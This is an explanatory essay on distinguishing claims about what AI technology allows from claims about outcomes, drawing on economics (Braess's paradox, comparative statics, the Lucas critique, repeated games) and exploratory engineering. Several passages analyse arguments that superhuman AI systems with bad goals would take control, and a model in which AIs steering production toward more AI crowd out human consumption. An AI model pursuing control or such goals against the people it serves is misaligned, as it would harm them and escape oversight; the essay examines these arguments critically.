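# Separating what technology allows from what people and AIs would do in arguments about advanced AI

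## What is the difference between a claim about technology and a claim about outcomes?

Predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work, usually rest on two sorts of claim. Claims about technology concern what machines can do, with what inputs and at what cost. Claims about outcomes concern what happens once people, firms, governments and perhaps the AI systems themselves have responded to the machines and to one another. "An AI system can find a flaw in this bank's software overnight" is a claim about technology. "Theft from banks by computer will become common" is a claim about outcomes, and it follows from the first only if we also assume that somebody wants to rob the bank and that the bank has not already run the same system on its own software. People who argue about AI often leave such assumptions out, so two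 of them can agree on everything they have said about the machines and still disagree about the future without seeing why.

Economists have terms for this distinction. A *primitive* is something a model takes as given, such as technology, preferences, resources, information or rules. *General Equilibrium* (Levin, 2006) sets out the simplest model of trade, in which the primitives are what each person owns at the start and how much each person likes each good. A *technological primitive* is an assumption about what is possible, with what inputs and at what cost, regardless of what anyone chooses to do. Economists call anything fixed outside a model *exogenous* and anything determined inside it *endogenous*. In a model of a taxi market, the cost of a driverless car might be exogenous, while fares and the number of human drivers would be endogenous.

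An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice, given what the others do. An equilibrium can still be miserable for everyone in it. An *equilibrium claim* is a statement about the outcome after all parties have responded to one another. Even a full list of primitives may not determine that outcome. Levin gives an example of an economy with two people and two goods in which the same belongings and tastes allow three different equilibria.

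In *The anatomy of an economic model*, a lecture at the University of Copenhagen, Wohlfart has students write a model in two columns, with "technology and preferences" on the left and "behavior and equilibrium" on the right. With only the left column, they can work out which divisions of the goods would waste nothing. To predict which division will come about, they also need the right column, which states what each person is trying to achieve and what has to hold for everyone's decisions to fit together.

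Arguments in ordinary prose usually rely on a *bridging premise*, an often unstated assumption that leads from "this is possible" to "this will happen". "If it is profitable, somebody will build it" and "if the weapon exists, somebody will use it" are both bridging premises. Either may be true, but that depends on people and their circumstances, so engineering knowledge can't establish it.

### A new road that slows everyone down

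The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 how much an outcome can differ from what a technology allows. His paper, translated into English in 2005 as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, is about drivers choosing routes through a road network. Easley and Kleinberg's textbook chapter *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012) has the version with the now usual numbers, and Rathour's *Braess's Paradox* (2021) presents the same example as a formal game.

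Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end, either through town A or through town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes N/100 minutes, where N is the number of cars on it. The road from A to the end is wide and takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, first wide and then narrow. If all the drivers went through A, each would need 4,000/100 + 45 = 85 minutes. If they split evenly, each would need 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. The even split is the equilibrium, because whenever one route carries more cars, it is slower and some of its drivers can save time by switching.

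Now somebody opens a free link from A to B that takes no time. A driver can go from the start to A, across to B and on to the end, using both narrow roads and avoiding the wide ones. The first driver to try this gets through in about 40 minutes. Others follow and the narrow roads fill up, but each driver still saves time by switching, because with only 4,000 cars a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide road takes 45. All 4,000 drivers end up on the new route, and each needs 4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85.

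The network did improve in the sense that every trip that was possible before is still possible, and no road is slower than it was for a given number of cars. A dispatcher who could assign routes could even use the link to cut the average trip slightly below the old time, to about 64.7 minutes, by sending 500 drivers across it and dividing the rest evenly between the old routes. But drivers on the old routes would then need 67.5 minutes while those on the link needed 45, and nothing would stop the slower drivers from switching to the link. Braess's web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, says there is no real paradox here and attributes the surprise to confusing an equilibrium with an optimum.

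So the trip took 80 minutes because of the roads, drivers who each care only about their own travel time, and the lack of any rule limiting use of the link. On the same roads, a toll that drivers regard as equal to 25 minutes of their time would empty the link and restore the 65-minute trip.

In the chapter text that Rathour reproduces, Easley and Kleinberg say that a new road makes trips longer only under the right combination of conditions. They do give a real case from Seoul, where travel times improved after the city tore down a six-lane highway to build a park, even though traffic stayed about the same. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new link can lengthen the equilibrium trip by at most a third. Knowing the technology therefore narrows the range of outcomes, but in Braess's example it doesn't settle even whether the trip gets longer or shorter.

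### Sorting the premises of a familiar argument

A common argument about AI is that "AI will outperform humans at everything, so humans will lose control." The conclusion depends on several unstated premises. Here is one way to supply them, with each statement sorted by kind.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI systems can do every task better and more cheaply than any person. | Technology |
| Some of these systems have aims that conflict with people's aims. | Preferences |
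| AI systems may hold money, make contracts and run organisations without a person's approval. | Institutions |
| Whoever does everything better ends up in control. | Outcome |
| Humans lose control. | Outcome (the conclusion) |

The fourth statement needs the most scrutiny. It is an equilibrium claim, because it describes how things end after every party has done what it can. This is easy to miss because it looks like general knowledge that anyone may bring to the argument, and the short version leaves it unstated. It also repeats the conclusion without the word "humans". Somebody who doubts that humans will lose control therefore has no reason to grant it, and somebody who believes it needs to derive it from the three statements above it and explain what people would do in the meantime.

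It is also doubtful that greater intelligence generally brings greater power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and that the large differences in power among people do not seem to follow differences in intelligence. Much of what a clever person can do today depends on being employed, paid and listened to. If the earnings from an AI system's work go to its human owner, the system can be better than anyone at its job and gain little power from it. Who gets the earnings depends on law and ownership, the subject of the third row of the table, so an engineer could not settle it by measuring the system. The animal comparison is weaker evidence, because elephants have no use for controlling gnats.

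Grace also writes out the longer case for catastrophe, gathered from conversations among people who worry about it, and it contains the same slip. Its final step is that if most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, "the future will very likely be bad", because such systems "would be capable of taking control". Given the number of systems and the resources they start with, whether they could take control is a question about technology. Whether they would do so depends on what else they could do to get what they want, and how much effort each option would take. Grace gives the example that control of the universe would no doubt help a person find a partner, but getting it would take so much effort that nobody sensible tries it as a first step. An AI system might need much less effort to take control, but calling it "capable" doesn't tell us how much less.

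People who find the argument convincing can reply that the stronger the technological premise is, the weaker the social premises can be. If fifty companies could each build a system able to kill everyone, the only bridging premise needed is that at least one of them would build and run it, which is a modest assumption. This is a legitimate way to argue, and it makes clear that the conclusion depends mainly on whether the technology will be that destructive and that easy to obtain. But it is a different argument from the one in the table, because being better at every task does not necessarily mean being able to kill everyone.

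An argument meant to assume very little can still start from a claim about outcomes. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* criticizes arguments about extinction for assuming too much and leaving their assumptions unstated. It offers two premises instead: AI is likely to change every aspect of life with astounding speed, and fast change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things. The first premise is already a claim about outcomes, because the speed of change in daily life depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, what regulators allow and what customers accept. This is less of a problem here than in most such arguments, since the paper concludes only that things could go badly, and showing that an outcome is possible takes far fewer assumptions about what people and AIs would do than forecasting it.

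### Words that hide an outcome inside a capability

People confuse the two kinds of claim partly because some words can express either. Saying that an AI system will "dominate" chess means that it will play better than its opponents. If it is said to "dominate" the economy, that could mean either that it outperforms its competitors or that it is in charge. A writer can show that a system would outperform its competitors and then use "dominate" as if that also showed it would be in charge.

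"Race" has the same ambiguity when applied to groups of people. It can mean that two laboratories are close in ability, or that each is hurrying and cutting corners because the other is. Laboratories close in ability may not hurry if they have agreed on a pace or if neither gains much by being first. "Decisive advantage" is worse because it includes the outcome in the description of the lead. Anyone who says that a country three months ahead in AI would have a decisive advantage is assuming how the contest ends, without accounting for what its rivals would do during those months. "Control" and "power" are vague too, as Grace says. Grace also objects that people treat control as a fixed quantity, so that humans must lose whatever machines gain.

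A plain test is to replace the suspect word with "can" and then with "will", and see whether the evidence supports both sentences.

The test applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Optimists' usual bridging premise is "markets will adjust". The economist Brian Albrecht uses a careful version of it in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He is responding to a scenario in which AI replaces workers, the workers spend less, and firms respond by investing in still more AI, in a spiral with "no natural brake". Albrecht answers that prices are the brake, because prices fall when supply grows, and people buy more when prices fall. This mechanism is real, and it is a fair reply to the claim that nothing pushes back. But it doesn't establish where the adjustment stops, and a labour market can reach equilibrium at a wage too low to live on. Past experience doesn't guarantee that new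 jobs will appear, either. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so while human labour was the bottleneck.

The claim that "markets will adjust" can be true even when the outcome is catastrophic. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI helps to produce more AI, so machines that steer production towards machines can crowd out those that serve consumers. If people cannot see perfectly what the systems are doing, consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the model's only stable competitive equilibrium, where the market has fully adjusted. This is a theoretical result that depends on the model's assumptions.

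People can also make the reverse mistake of inferring what a technology is like from its outcomes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", partly on the grounds that people adopt it slowly. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuses them of jumping from "impacts arrive gradually" to the view that AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. Whether or not that is fair to them, the objection to the inference is sound, because slow adoption alone doesn't show what the technology is like. Hospitals may be slow to use AI because it is unreliable, or because their insurers and regulators are cautious about AI that works very well.

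### How far writers on AI have drawn the distinction

The distinction is common in economics, and no single work seems to have introduced it to the debate about AI. Writers on AI have usually applied it to one dispute at a time. The economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warn of extinction had never produced a model whose assumptions others could inspect, and *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* supplies one in reply. Forecasts of the annual growth that AI will add range from 0.1% to 30%, and Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces the spread to three assumptions. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticizes economists for using models that implicitly hold the structure of society fixed while the machines change.

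Other writers have drawn similar distinctions. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) divides the troubles with AI by whether the technology or the market's incentives cause them, but doesn't identify which statements are assumptions and which are results. *Why They Disagree* (2025) comes closer, breaking the views of public figures into factual premises, causal premises and forecasts. One factual premise, from the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that security systems have holes which a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit, and that is a claim about technology. The claim that "automation displaces people in terms of employment" depends on what employers, customers and the displaced workers do next, but it is classed as a causal premise, as though it described how a machine works.

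## How do economists keep assumptions and results apart?

Economists keep assumptions and results apart mostly by habit. They write down the assumptions first, in much the same order each time, and then work out what follows. *How to Build an Economic Model in Your Spare Time* (Varian, 1997) sets out the routine for graduate students. Varian says that in nearly all economic models, people make choices to get what they want, within constraints, and something adjusts until the choices are consistent with one another. So the modeller asks who is choosing, what limits them, how they interact and what adjusts when their choices clash. The modeller then works through the simplest possible example, such as two people and two goods in a single period, and a few more examples before writing down a general model.

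One of Varian's own papers follows this routine. While shopping for a television, Varian noticed that prices jumped around from week to week. He wondered why shops ever charged the high price, since anyone who knew that a sale was coming would wait for it. His model assumes only that shops want profit, that shoppers want a cheap television, and that some shoppers read the advertisements while others don't. The price adjusts, and the result is that shops hold sales from time to time, because sales let them charge informed and uninformed shoppers different prices. When Varian had an assistant go through a couple of years of the *Ann Arbor News*, television prices there followed a similar pattern.

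The questions in Varian's essay do not explicitly cover what people know, in what order they move or what they can commit to. Game theorists, who study situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose, state these assumptions because any of them can change the result. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a chain with shops in 20 towns and a possible rival in each, deciding one after another whether to open. The chain wants the rivals to expect a price war, but each rival moves first, and once it has opened, a price war costs the chain more than sharing the market. In the twentieth town there is no later rival to deter, so the chain will share. The rivals can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the twentieth rival, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier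 town, so rivals open in all 20. If the chain could commit beforehand to a price war against every rival that opens, they would all stay out, even though the shops, costs and customers would be the same.

The modeller also has to choose a *solution concept*, the rule for which outcomes count as predictions. The usual one is *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Braess's drivers reached one when none of them could save time by switching alone. "The chain always fights and no rival ever opens" is also a Nash equilibrium, because the chain loses nothing by making a threat that nobody tests. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* is stricter. It also requires that people would want to carry out their threats if tested, which rules out the chain's bluff.

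People most easily skip the last step, asking what adjusts. The AI crisis scenario that Albrecht criticizes in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* omits other adjustments besides falling prices, which would slow the decline. In the scenario, a software company loses revenue because its customers are cutting staff, but Albrecht points out that the customers' costs fall too. The scenario also includes "Ghost GDP", output that enters the national accounts but never circulates. But every dollar of output is somebody's income, so the machines' owners consume or save whatever income workers lose to them. A slump is still possible, and Albrecht grants that downward spirals happen, but anyone who forecasts one has to explain why prices and spending would fail to stop it.

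### Asking what moved the price

Economists can change one assumption, solve the model again and see how the outcome changes. They call this *comparative statics*.

Suppose that when a taxi ride costs P dollars, passengers in a city want (100 − 5P) thousand rides a day and drivers offer 5P thousand. At a fare of $8, passengers want 60 thousand rides and drivers offer 40 thousand, so passengers queue and drivers find they can charge more. At $10, both numbers are 50 thousand, and the fare stops rising.

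If fuel becomes more expensive and drivers need $4 more per ride to offer as many rides as before, they offer 5(P − 4) thousand rides. The new equilibrium is a fare of $12 with 40 thousand rides. If instead the city grows and passengers want 120 − 5P thousand rides, the fare also rises to $12, but the number of rides rises to 60 thousand. Someone who knows only that fares rose from $10 to $12 can't tell whether people are taking more taxi rides or fewer.

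The economist Scott Sumner made this point a maxim in the title of a blog post, *Never reason from a price change* (2010). The title of a later post gives the reason, *In economics, price changes don’t have any effect, they are effects* (2014). According to a similar post published by Econlib, it is basically meaningless to ask whether it would be good if interest rates, copper prices or the dollar rose. All three might rise because the American economy is growing strongly, which would probably be good. Interest rates and the dollar might also rise because money is tight, which could be bad.

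Sumner updated the 2014 post to say that the rule applies to equilibrium prices. If the city council fixes the fare at $12 by law, the fare becomes a primitive and does have an effect. Passengers cut their rides to 40 thousand, while drivers would like to provide 60 thousand. Heckman (1999) makes the same distinction in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, saying that when supply and demand jointly determine a price, it makes no sense to speak of the causal effect of changing it, because the price cannot change unless something outside the market does.

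The rule also applies to news about AI. If the price of renting AI chips doubles, customers may have found valuable new uses for them, which would suggest that AI use is growing. Or a chip factory may have closed, which would suggest that AI use is about to shrink.

### When an old pattern stops holding

A city that has never taxed taxis is considering a 50% tax on every fare. Officials have no past results to look up, so to predict the effects they need to know how passengers and drivers each respond to prices. Heckman credits the economist Jacob Marschak with the clearest early statement of this point, which Marschak illustrated in 1953 with a new tax on a commodity.

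The city can learn both responses from its records if it knows why the fare changed each time. When only fuel costs changed, the fare rose from $10 to $12 and rides fell from 50 thousand to 40 thousand, so passengers take 5 thousand fewer rides for each extra dollar. When only the population changed, the same fare increase came with 10 thousand more rides, so drivers offer 5 thousand more for each extra dollar. From these two responses, officials can work out that under the tax drivers will receive $8, passengers will pay $12 and the city will have 40 thousand rides a day.

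This works because passengers presumably care about what they pay and not who gets the money, so a tax affects them like any other fare increase, which they have experienced before. Heckman says that without some such link to the past, we cannot use any data to forecast the effect of a new policy. He gives the example of a tax that changes at random in a world where taxes have always been predictable. The economist Frank Knight made the general point in 1921 that we face a problem because the future differs from the past, and can solve it only to the extent that the future resembles the past.

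Policy can also change the responses themselves. The economist Robert Lucas made this point, now called the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The forecasting models of the time consisted of equations fitted to past behaviour, such as how much firms invest at a given tax rate. But how much firms invest depends partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Equations that have forecast well for years may therefore fail when a government uses them to choose a new policy.

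Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had treated each credit as permanent, but governments often meant it to be temporary, so that firms would hurry to invest during a slump. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and equipment that loses 15% of its value a year. He calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could then raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one of the same size, because firms buy now what they would otherwise have bought later. If the credit is unavailable for five years on average and then available for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought that more realistic delays would lower the figure somewhat, but that the earlier estimates could still be several times too low.

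Inflation is a second example. Data from past decades seemed to show that a country could have more output and less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which wouldn't. They judge by how much each has varied in the past. Suppose the prices of individual products vary around the general level with a variance of 3, and the general level varies around what people expect with a variance of 1. Sellers attribute 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, of any unexpected price rise to their own market. If the government tries to exploit the pattern and, in doing so, raises the variance of the general level to 9, sellers attribute only 3/(3 + 9), or a quarter, to their own market, and an unexpected price rise of the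 same size increases output only a third as much as before. Steady inflation that everyone expects doesn't increase output at all.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by building on things the policy doesn't change. How strongly sellers respond to a price they believe is temporarily high depends on how well goods keep and on how willing people are to work more now and less later. Those are facts about technology and preferences, and Lucas expected them to be reasonably stable. The share of an unexpected price change that sellers attribute to their own market depends on the government's behaviour, so a forecaster has to work it out again for each policy.

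Economists have found this advice hard to follow. According to Heckman's review, the evidence that policy changes broke the old equations is mixed at best, although the supply shocks of the 1970s certainly upset them. The review also finds that decades of work have produced few stable estimates of preferences and technology. The logic of Lucas's argument still holds, because it shows only that a pattern can break. Economists need evidence to establish how often patterns break and how badly.

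New technology can undo a pattern much as new policy can. Albrecht argues that cheaper services create new demand, and points out that banks employed more tellers after cash machines arrived. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved into customer service and sales. That pattern depended on the machines being able to hand out cash but not sell mortgages. A forecast about AI that can do both has to start from how many branches customers would want and what work in them would still need a person.

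### Two petrol stations and more than one equilibrium

Levin's two-person economy had three possible equilibria, and two rivals who meet repeatedly can have many more. Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road. If both keep their prices high, each makes $5,000 a month. If only one undercuts, it makes $10,000 and its rival loses money. If both undercut, neither makes anything. In game theory, a station that keeps its price high is cooperating with its rival, at the expense of motorists, and one that undercuts is defecting. The payoffs are Rasmusen's, in thousands of dollars. They form a *prisoner's dilemma* because in a single month each station does better by undercutting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither undercuts than if both do.

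Now suppose that the stations face each other every month indefinitely, and that each values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Game theorists call this 0.9 the *discount factor*. Each station follows the rule "keep the price high until somebody undercuts, then undercut forever". If both stick to it, each station's profits are worth $5,000 + $5,000 × 0.9 + $5,000 × 0.9² and so on, which adds up to $5,000/(1 − 0.9) = $50,000. A station that undercuts gets $10,000 in the first month and nothing after that. Neither wants to undercut, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

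Defection is an equilibrium too. If the station across the road is going to undercut every month whatever happens, keeping a high price only loses money. The two stations can therefore end up with $50,000 each or with nothing, even with the same costs and the same patience. They could also keep prices high every other month, which would be worth about $26,000 to each, and neither would gain by breaking the pattern.

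The *folk theorem* generalizes this. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a version for players who value the future somewhat less than the present. If two players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the other could hold them down to can be an equilibrium. With three or more players, it must also be possible, roughly, to reward and punish them separately. The proof relies on the threat that players will punish anyone who departs from the agreed pattern, and anyone who fails to punish. Rasmusen concludes that in a game repeated without end, it is meaningless to say that some behaviour "arises in a perfect equilibrium", because almost any behaviour does.

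The primitives still determine what is possible. With the stations' payoffs, cooperation can last only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, the point at which 5/(1 − 0.5) equals the 10 from undercutting. Below that, undercutting every month is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin have a similar example in which many new equilibria appear at once when the discount factor reaches one half. Comparative statics gives a strange answer here, because if the stations become more patient and the factor rises from 0.4 to 0.6, cooperation becomes possible, but they may go on undercutting each other as before.

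A prediction therefore needs an argument for one equilibrium over the others. For example, the stations may have kept their prices high for years, and each may expect this to continue. A known end date can matter too. If both owners know that the road will close in 20 months, the reasoning about the chain of shops applies, and in theory they undercut each other from the first month. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often do cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might be slightly irrational, perhaps someone who repays kindness even against their own interest, and that a small suspicion is enough to make a good reputation worth having. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Fudenberg and Maskin also prove that a modeller can recover every outcome of the endless game by choosing the kind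 of irrationality. But people can then argue about which kind of irrationality is believable.

The argument that rival AI companies are bound to cheat on a safety agreement because they would gain by cheating holds only for a single month. Having to go on dealing with one another doesn't guarantee that they will keep the agreement either, since both cheating and compliance are possible when their dealings have no end.

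### Finding the assumptions that matter

Every model contains false assumptions, and most of them do no harm. To identify those that do, the economist Dani Rodrik asks whether an assumption is critical, meaning that changing it "in an arguably more realistic direction" would make a substantive difference to the conclusion. A Cato Institute review quotes this definition from his book *Economics Rules*.

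The review's example is the minimum wage. In the standard model, employers take the going wage as given, and a minimum wage above it reduces employment. In the other model, an employer is large enough to influence wages, and a minimum wage can increase employment. For example, an employer might have ten workers at $15 an hour and have to offer $16 to attract an eleventh. Everybody would then want $16, so the eleventh worker would add $26 an hour to the wage bill, $16 for the new worker and an extra dollar for each of the other ten. If a worker produces $20 worth of goods an hour, the employer doesn't hire. With a minimum wage of $16, the ten get their raise anyway, so the eleventh costs only $16 and the employer hires. The conclusion therefore depends on whether employers can influence wages. An economist who wants to know what a minimum wage would do in a particular town should find out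 how many employers there compete for the same workers.

Rodrik agrees, in a reply to two philosophers titled *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), that which assumptions are critical depends on the question. The taxi example assumed that demand and supply are linear in the fare. This assumption is harmless if the question is whether more expensive fuel means fewer rides, since the answer is the same for any demand that falls and any supply that grows as fares rise. It becomes critical if the city wants to know what would happen at a fare of $18, when nobody there has ever paid more than $12. Heckman notes that Marschak's method has this weakness, because Marschak also assumed linearity.

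Rodrik's motto is that any model is "a model, not the model", and that the skill lies in choosing one whose critical assumptions fit the case. An economist could still choose a model because they like its conclusion. Rodrik also concedes that several models may fit the facts even after an honest comparison. Rodrik thinks models still let economists agree on what they disagree about, as Robert Barro and Jason Furman did when they wrote together about an American tax reform despite having very different views on it.

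## How can anyone know what future technology will allow?

Nobody can look up the cost of a machine that doesn't exist yet the way a city can look up the cost of a taxi ride, so anyone who lists future technology among a model's primitives has to argue for it first. The more they claim about the technology, the more they have to show. The weakest claim is that it is consistent with the laws of physics. A stronger claim is that somebody could build it with a stated amount of money, energy or labour, and a stronger one still is that it will be available by a stated date.

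Physical theory or an example from nature can support the weakest claim, that a technology is possible. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. A claim about cost needs a design detailed enough for other people to add up the materials and energy and look for the part that would fail. A claim about a date also needs a forecast of who will fund the work, how much they will spend and how many attempts will fail. Funders respond to rivals, customers and governments, so a date is at least partly an equilibrium claim, even when it appears in a list of technical assumptions.

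Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, uses rockets as an example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion. The speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass at launch divided by its mass when the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 tonnes at launch for each tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh more than 70,000 tonnes for each tonne that escapes. Air resistance and the slow climb make both figures worse, but liquid fuel could still do the job and gunpowder couldn't. The equation doesn't show when anyone will build a rocket.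 The first rocket reached space in 1944, 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's derivation, once the German army had paid for a missile.

### Designs with room for error

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for proposing machines that build things atom by atom, calls this kind of work *exploratory engineering*. He says it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside "the time-bound consequences of human actions" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*). This is nearly the distinction between a technological primitive and an equilibrium claim. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, not to a product as in ordinary engineering.

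Nobody can test such a design, so the designer leaves wide margins. Suppose known physics implies a tiny motor could deliver 100 watts, and the rest of the machine needs only 10. The machine will still run if the estimate is ten times too high. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reports that Drexler therefore describes the result as a lower bound on what future technology can do. Later engineers with better tools should manage at least as much. They probably won't build that machine, because a design with such large margins is likely to be heavier, slower and more expensive than one they have been able to test.

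Having several ways to do each job is another kind of margin. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's example of a microscopic system with five essential parts, including a motor and a vacuum pump, and ten plausible ways to make each part. If each way has an even chance of working, a designer who picks one way for each part and can't change it has a chance of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, that all five parts work. But the chance that every part has at least one working version is (1 − (1/2)¹⁰)⁵, or about 99.5%. Finding a flaw in the published motor design therefore doesn't show that the system is impossible.

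The calculation treats the options as independent, which is the assumption most open to challenge. If all ten motors depend on the same mistaken idea about friction between atoms, having ten is little better than having one. The parts also have to work together. A lower bound gives no information about what lies above it, so failing to find a design is weak evidence that none exists.

### Sending probes to every reachable galaxy

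*Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, is an ambitious piece of exploratory engineering. It concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations if intelligent life is likely to arise. Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by arguing that a civilization able to spread between stars could spread between galaxies fairly easily.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Armstrong and Sandberg took a published 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. Material from a planet would become a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm would power the launch of probes, and each probe would build more probes on arrival. They concluded that within decades humanity could begin to colonize every galaxy it can still reach.

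The six hours in the title refer to the Sun's entire output over that time, about 8 × 10³⁰ joules at 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. That would cover humanity's present energy use for roughly 13 billion years. Getting one kilogram up to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, so six hours of output could launch roughly 600 trillion one-kilogram probes at that speed, or about 15 trillion at 99% of the speed of light. This rough estimate leaves out the fuel a probe needs to slow down, the energy the launcher wastes and the probes lost to dust on the way, all of which would raise the energy needed. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there would cut it by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, according to a LessWrong summary of the paper's claims.

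The energy estimate is the most certain part of the argument, since it depends only on the probes' mass and speed. Whether the probes can be built is less certain, because nobody has yet made a machine that can land on a bare rock and copy itself. The claim that humanity could start within decades depends on somebody doing so.

The energy figures are also no reason to go. *Silence in the sky*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, raises the question of why we would want to. The Fermi paradox needs only a very weak assumption about motive. SciTechDaily's report on the paper explains that if advanced civilizations all refrain from expanding, the tendency must be so strong that not one of them, across billions of galaxies and billions of years, chose otherwise. If a million civilizations each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding, some would almost certainly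 have done so. A forecast about humanity needs a stronger assumption, because with the same odds we would almost certainly stay at home. Even the argument about aliens weakens if every advanced civilization discovers the same reason not to expand.

### From automated research to Dyson swarms

Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a year or two after AIs take over AI research, they will likely develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI divides the argument into two steps. First, AIs become far better than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. Then enough of these expert AIs produce the technologies within a couple of years. The second step assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding such technologies back, and hardly anyone has checked whether that is true. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop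 than an axe, however good the workers are.

The essay proposes estimating what future technology will allow one technology at a time. Someone defines the technology concretely, specifies the AIs' abilities, number, speed and the machinery they control, and then estimates how long the AIs would need or what resources they would use. Repeating the estimate with one assumption changed applies the method of comparative statics to engineering.

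Epoch AI gives no estimate of its own for Dyson swarms or nanotechnology. It could think of only one public study that does exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and finds that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

Forecasts of large-scale technology depend heavily on doubling times. A one-gigawatt power plant would have to double about 58 times to match the output of the Sun, which takes about five years at one doubling a month and 58 years at one a year. So one person may expect a Dyson swarm within a few years of automated research, and another may expect to die before seeing one, even if they agree about how clever the AIs will be. They may disagree only about how fast solar collectors and factories can copy themselves, and whether a rate possible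 on Earth would hold when the raw material is another planet.

One way to judge what future technology will allow is to look at what living things already do. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites animals as proof that a largely self-contained industrial base can double in one to three days, using air, power and simple feed. Epoch AI accepts that such examples prove physical things can double very fast but considers them weak evidence about AI. A fly's design already exists, but engineers would have to work out a different one for a machine that makes solar panels, and the question at issue is how long that would take.

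Epoch AI argues that we can estimate what a superintelligence could build without predicting how it would think, by starting with a billion AIs that merely match top human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, so could a billion smarter ones. This is Drexler's lower bound again, applied to the engineers instead of the machine. The argument can't show what smarter AIs would be unable to build, because they might succeed where expert-level AIs would fail.

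The method's record is encouraging but hard to judge. Besides Tsiolkovsky, Epoch AI cites Arthur C. Clarke. He described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI admits it picked successes, and nobody has counted the failures.

### Will people build everything they can?

Even a sound estimate of what AIs could build isn't a forecast without a premise linking what is possible to what will happen. One very general premise of this kind is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*. In the version in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't stop. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, limits the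 conjecture to important basic capabilities, so it doesn't imply that humanity will one day build every odd machine it could.

The conjecture moves directly from the weakest kind of claim about technology to a claim about the outcome, without estimating cost. The reasonable case for it is that a basic capability has many uses and can usually be obtained in several ways, so over thousands of years somebody will probably want it enough to get it.

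Bostrom recognizes that the conjecture could be false. A technology might break no law of physics and still be too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or development might continue in general while everyone leaves one capability alone, either because a cheaper substitute came first or because a government that feared it was strong enough to enforce a ban. The conjecture also applies only if development doesn't cease. A catastrophe or a deliberate halt could end development, and some of the technologies under discussion could cause the catastrophe. Continued effort is a premise of the conjecture, but what people try to invent depends on what is profitable and legal.

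"Eventually" sets no date, so the conjecture can't support a claim about AI in the next ten years. It also doesn't show that anyone will use a capability once it exists. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 until 2003 and then stopped, although people still knew how to do it.

### A limit that turned out to be false

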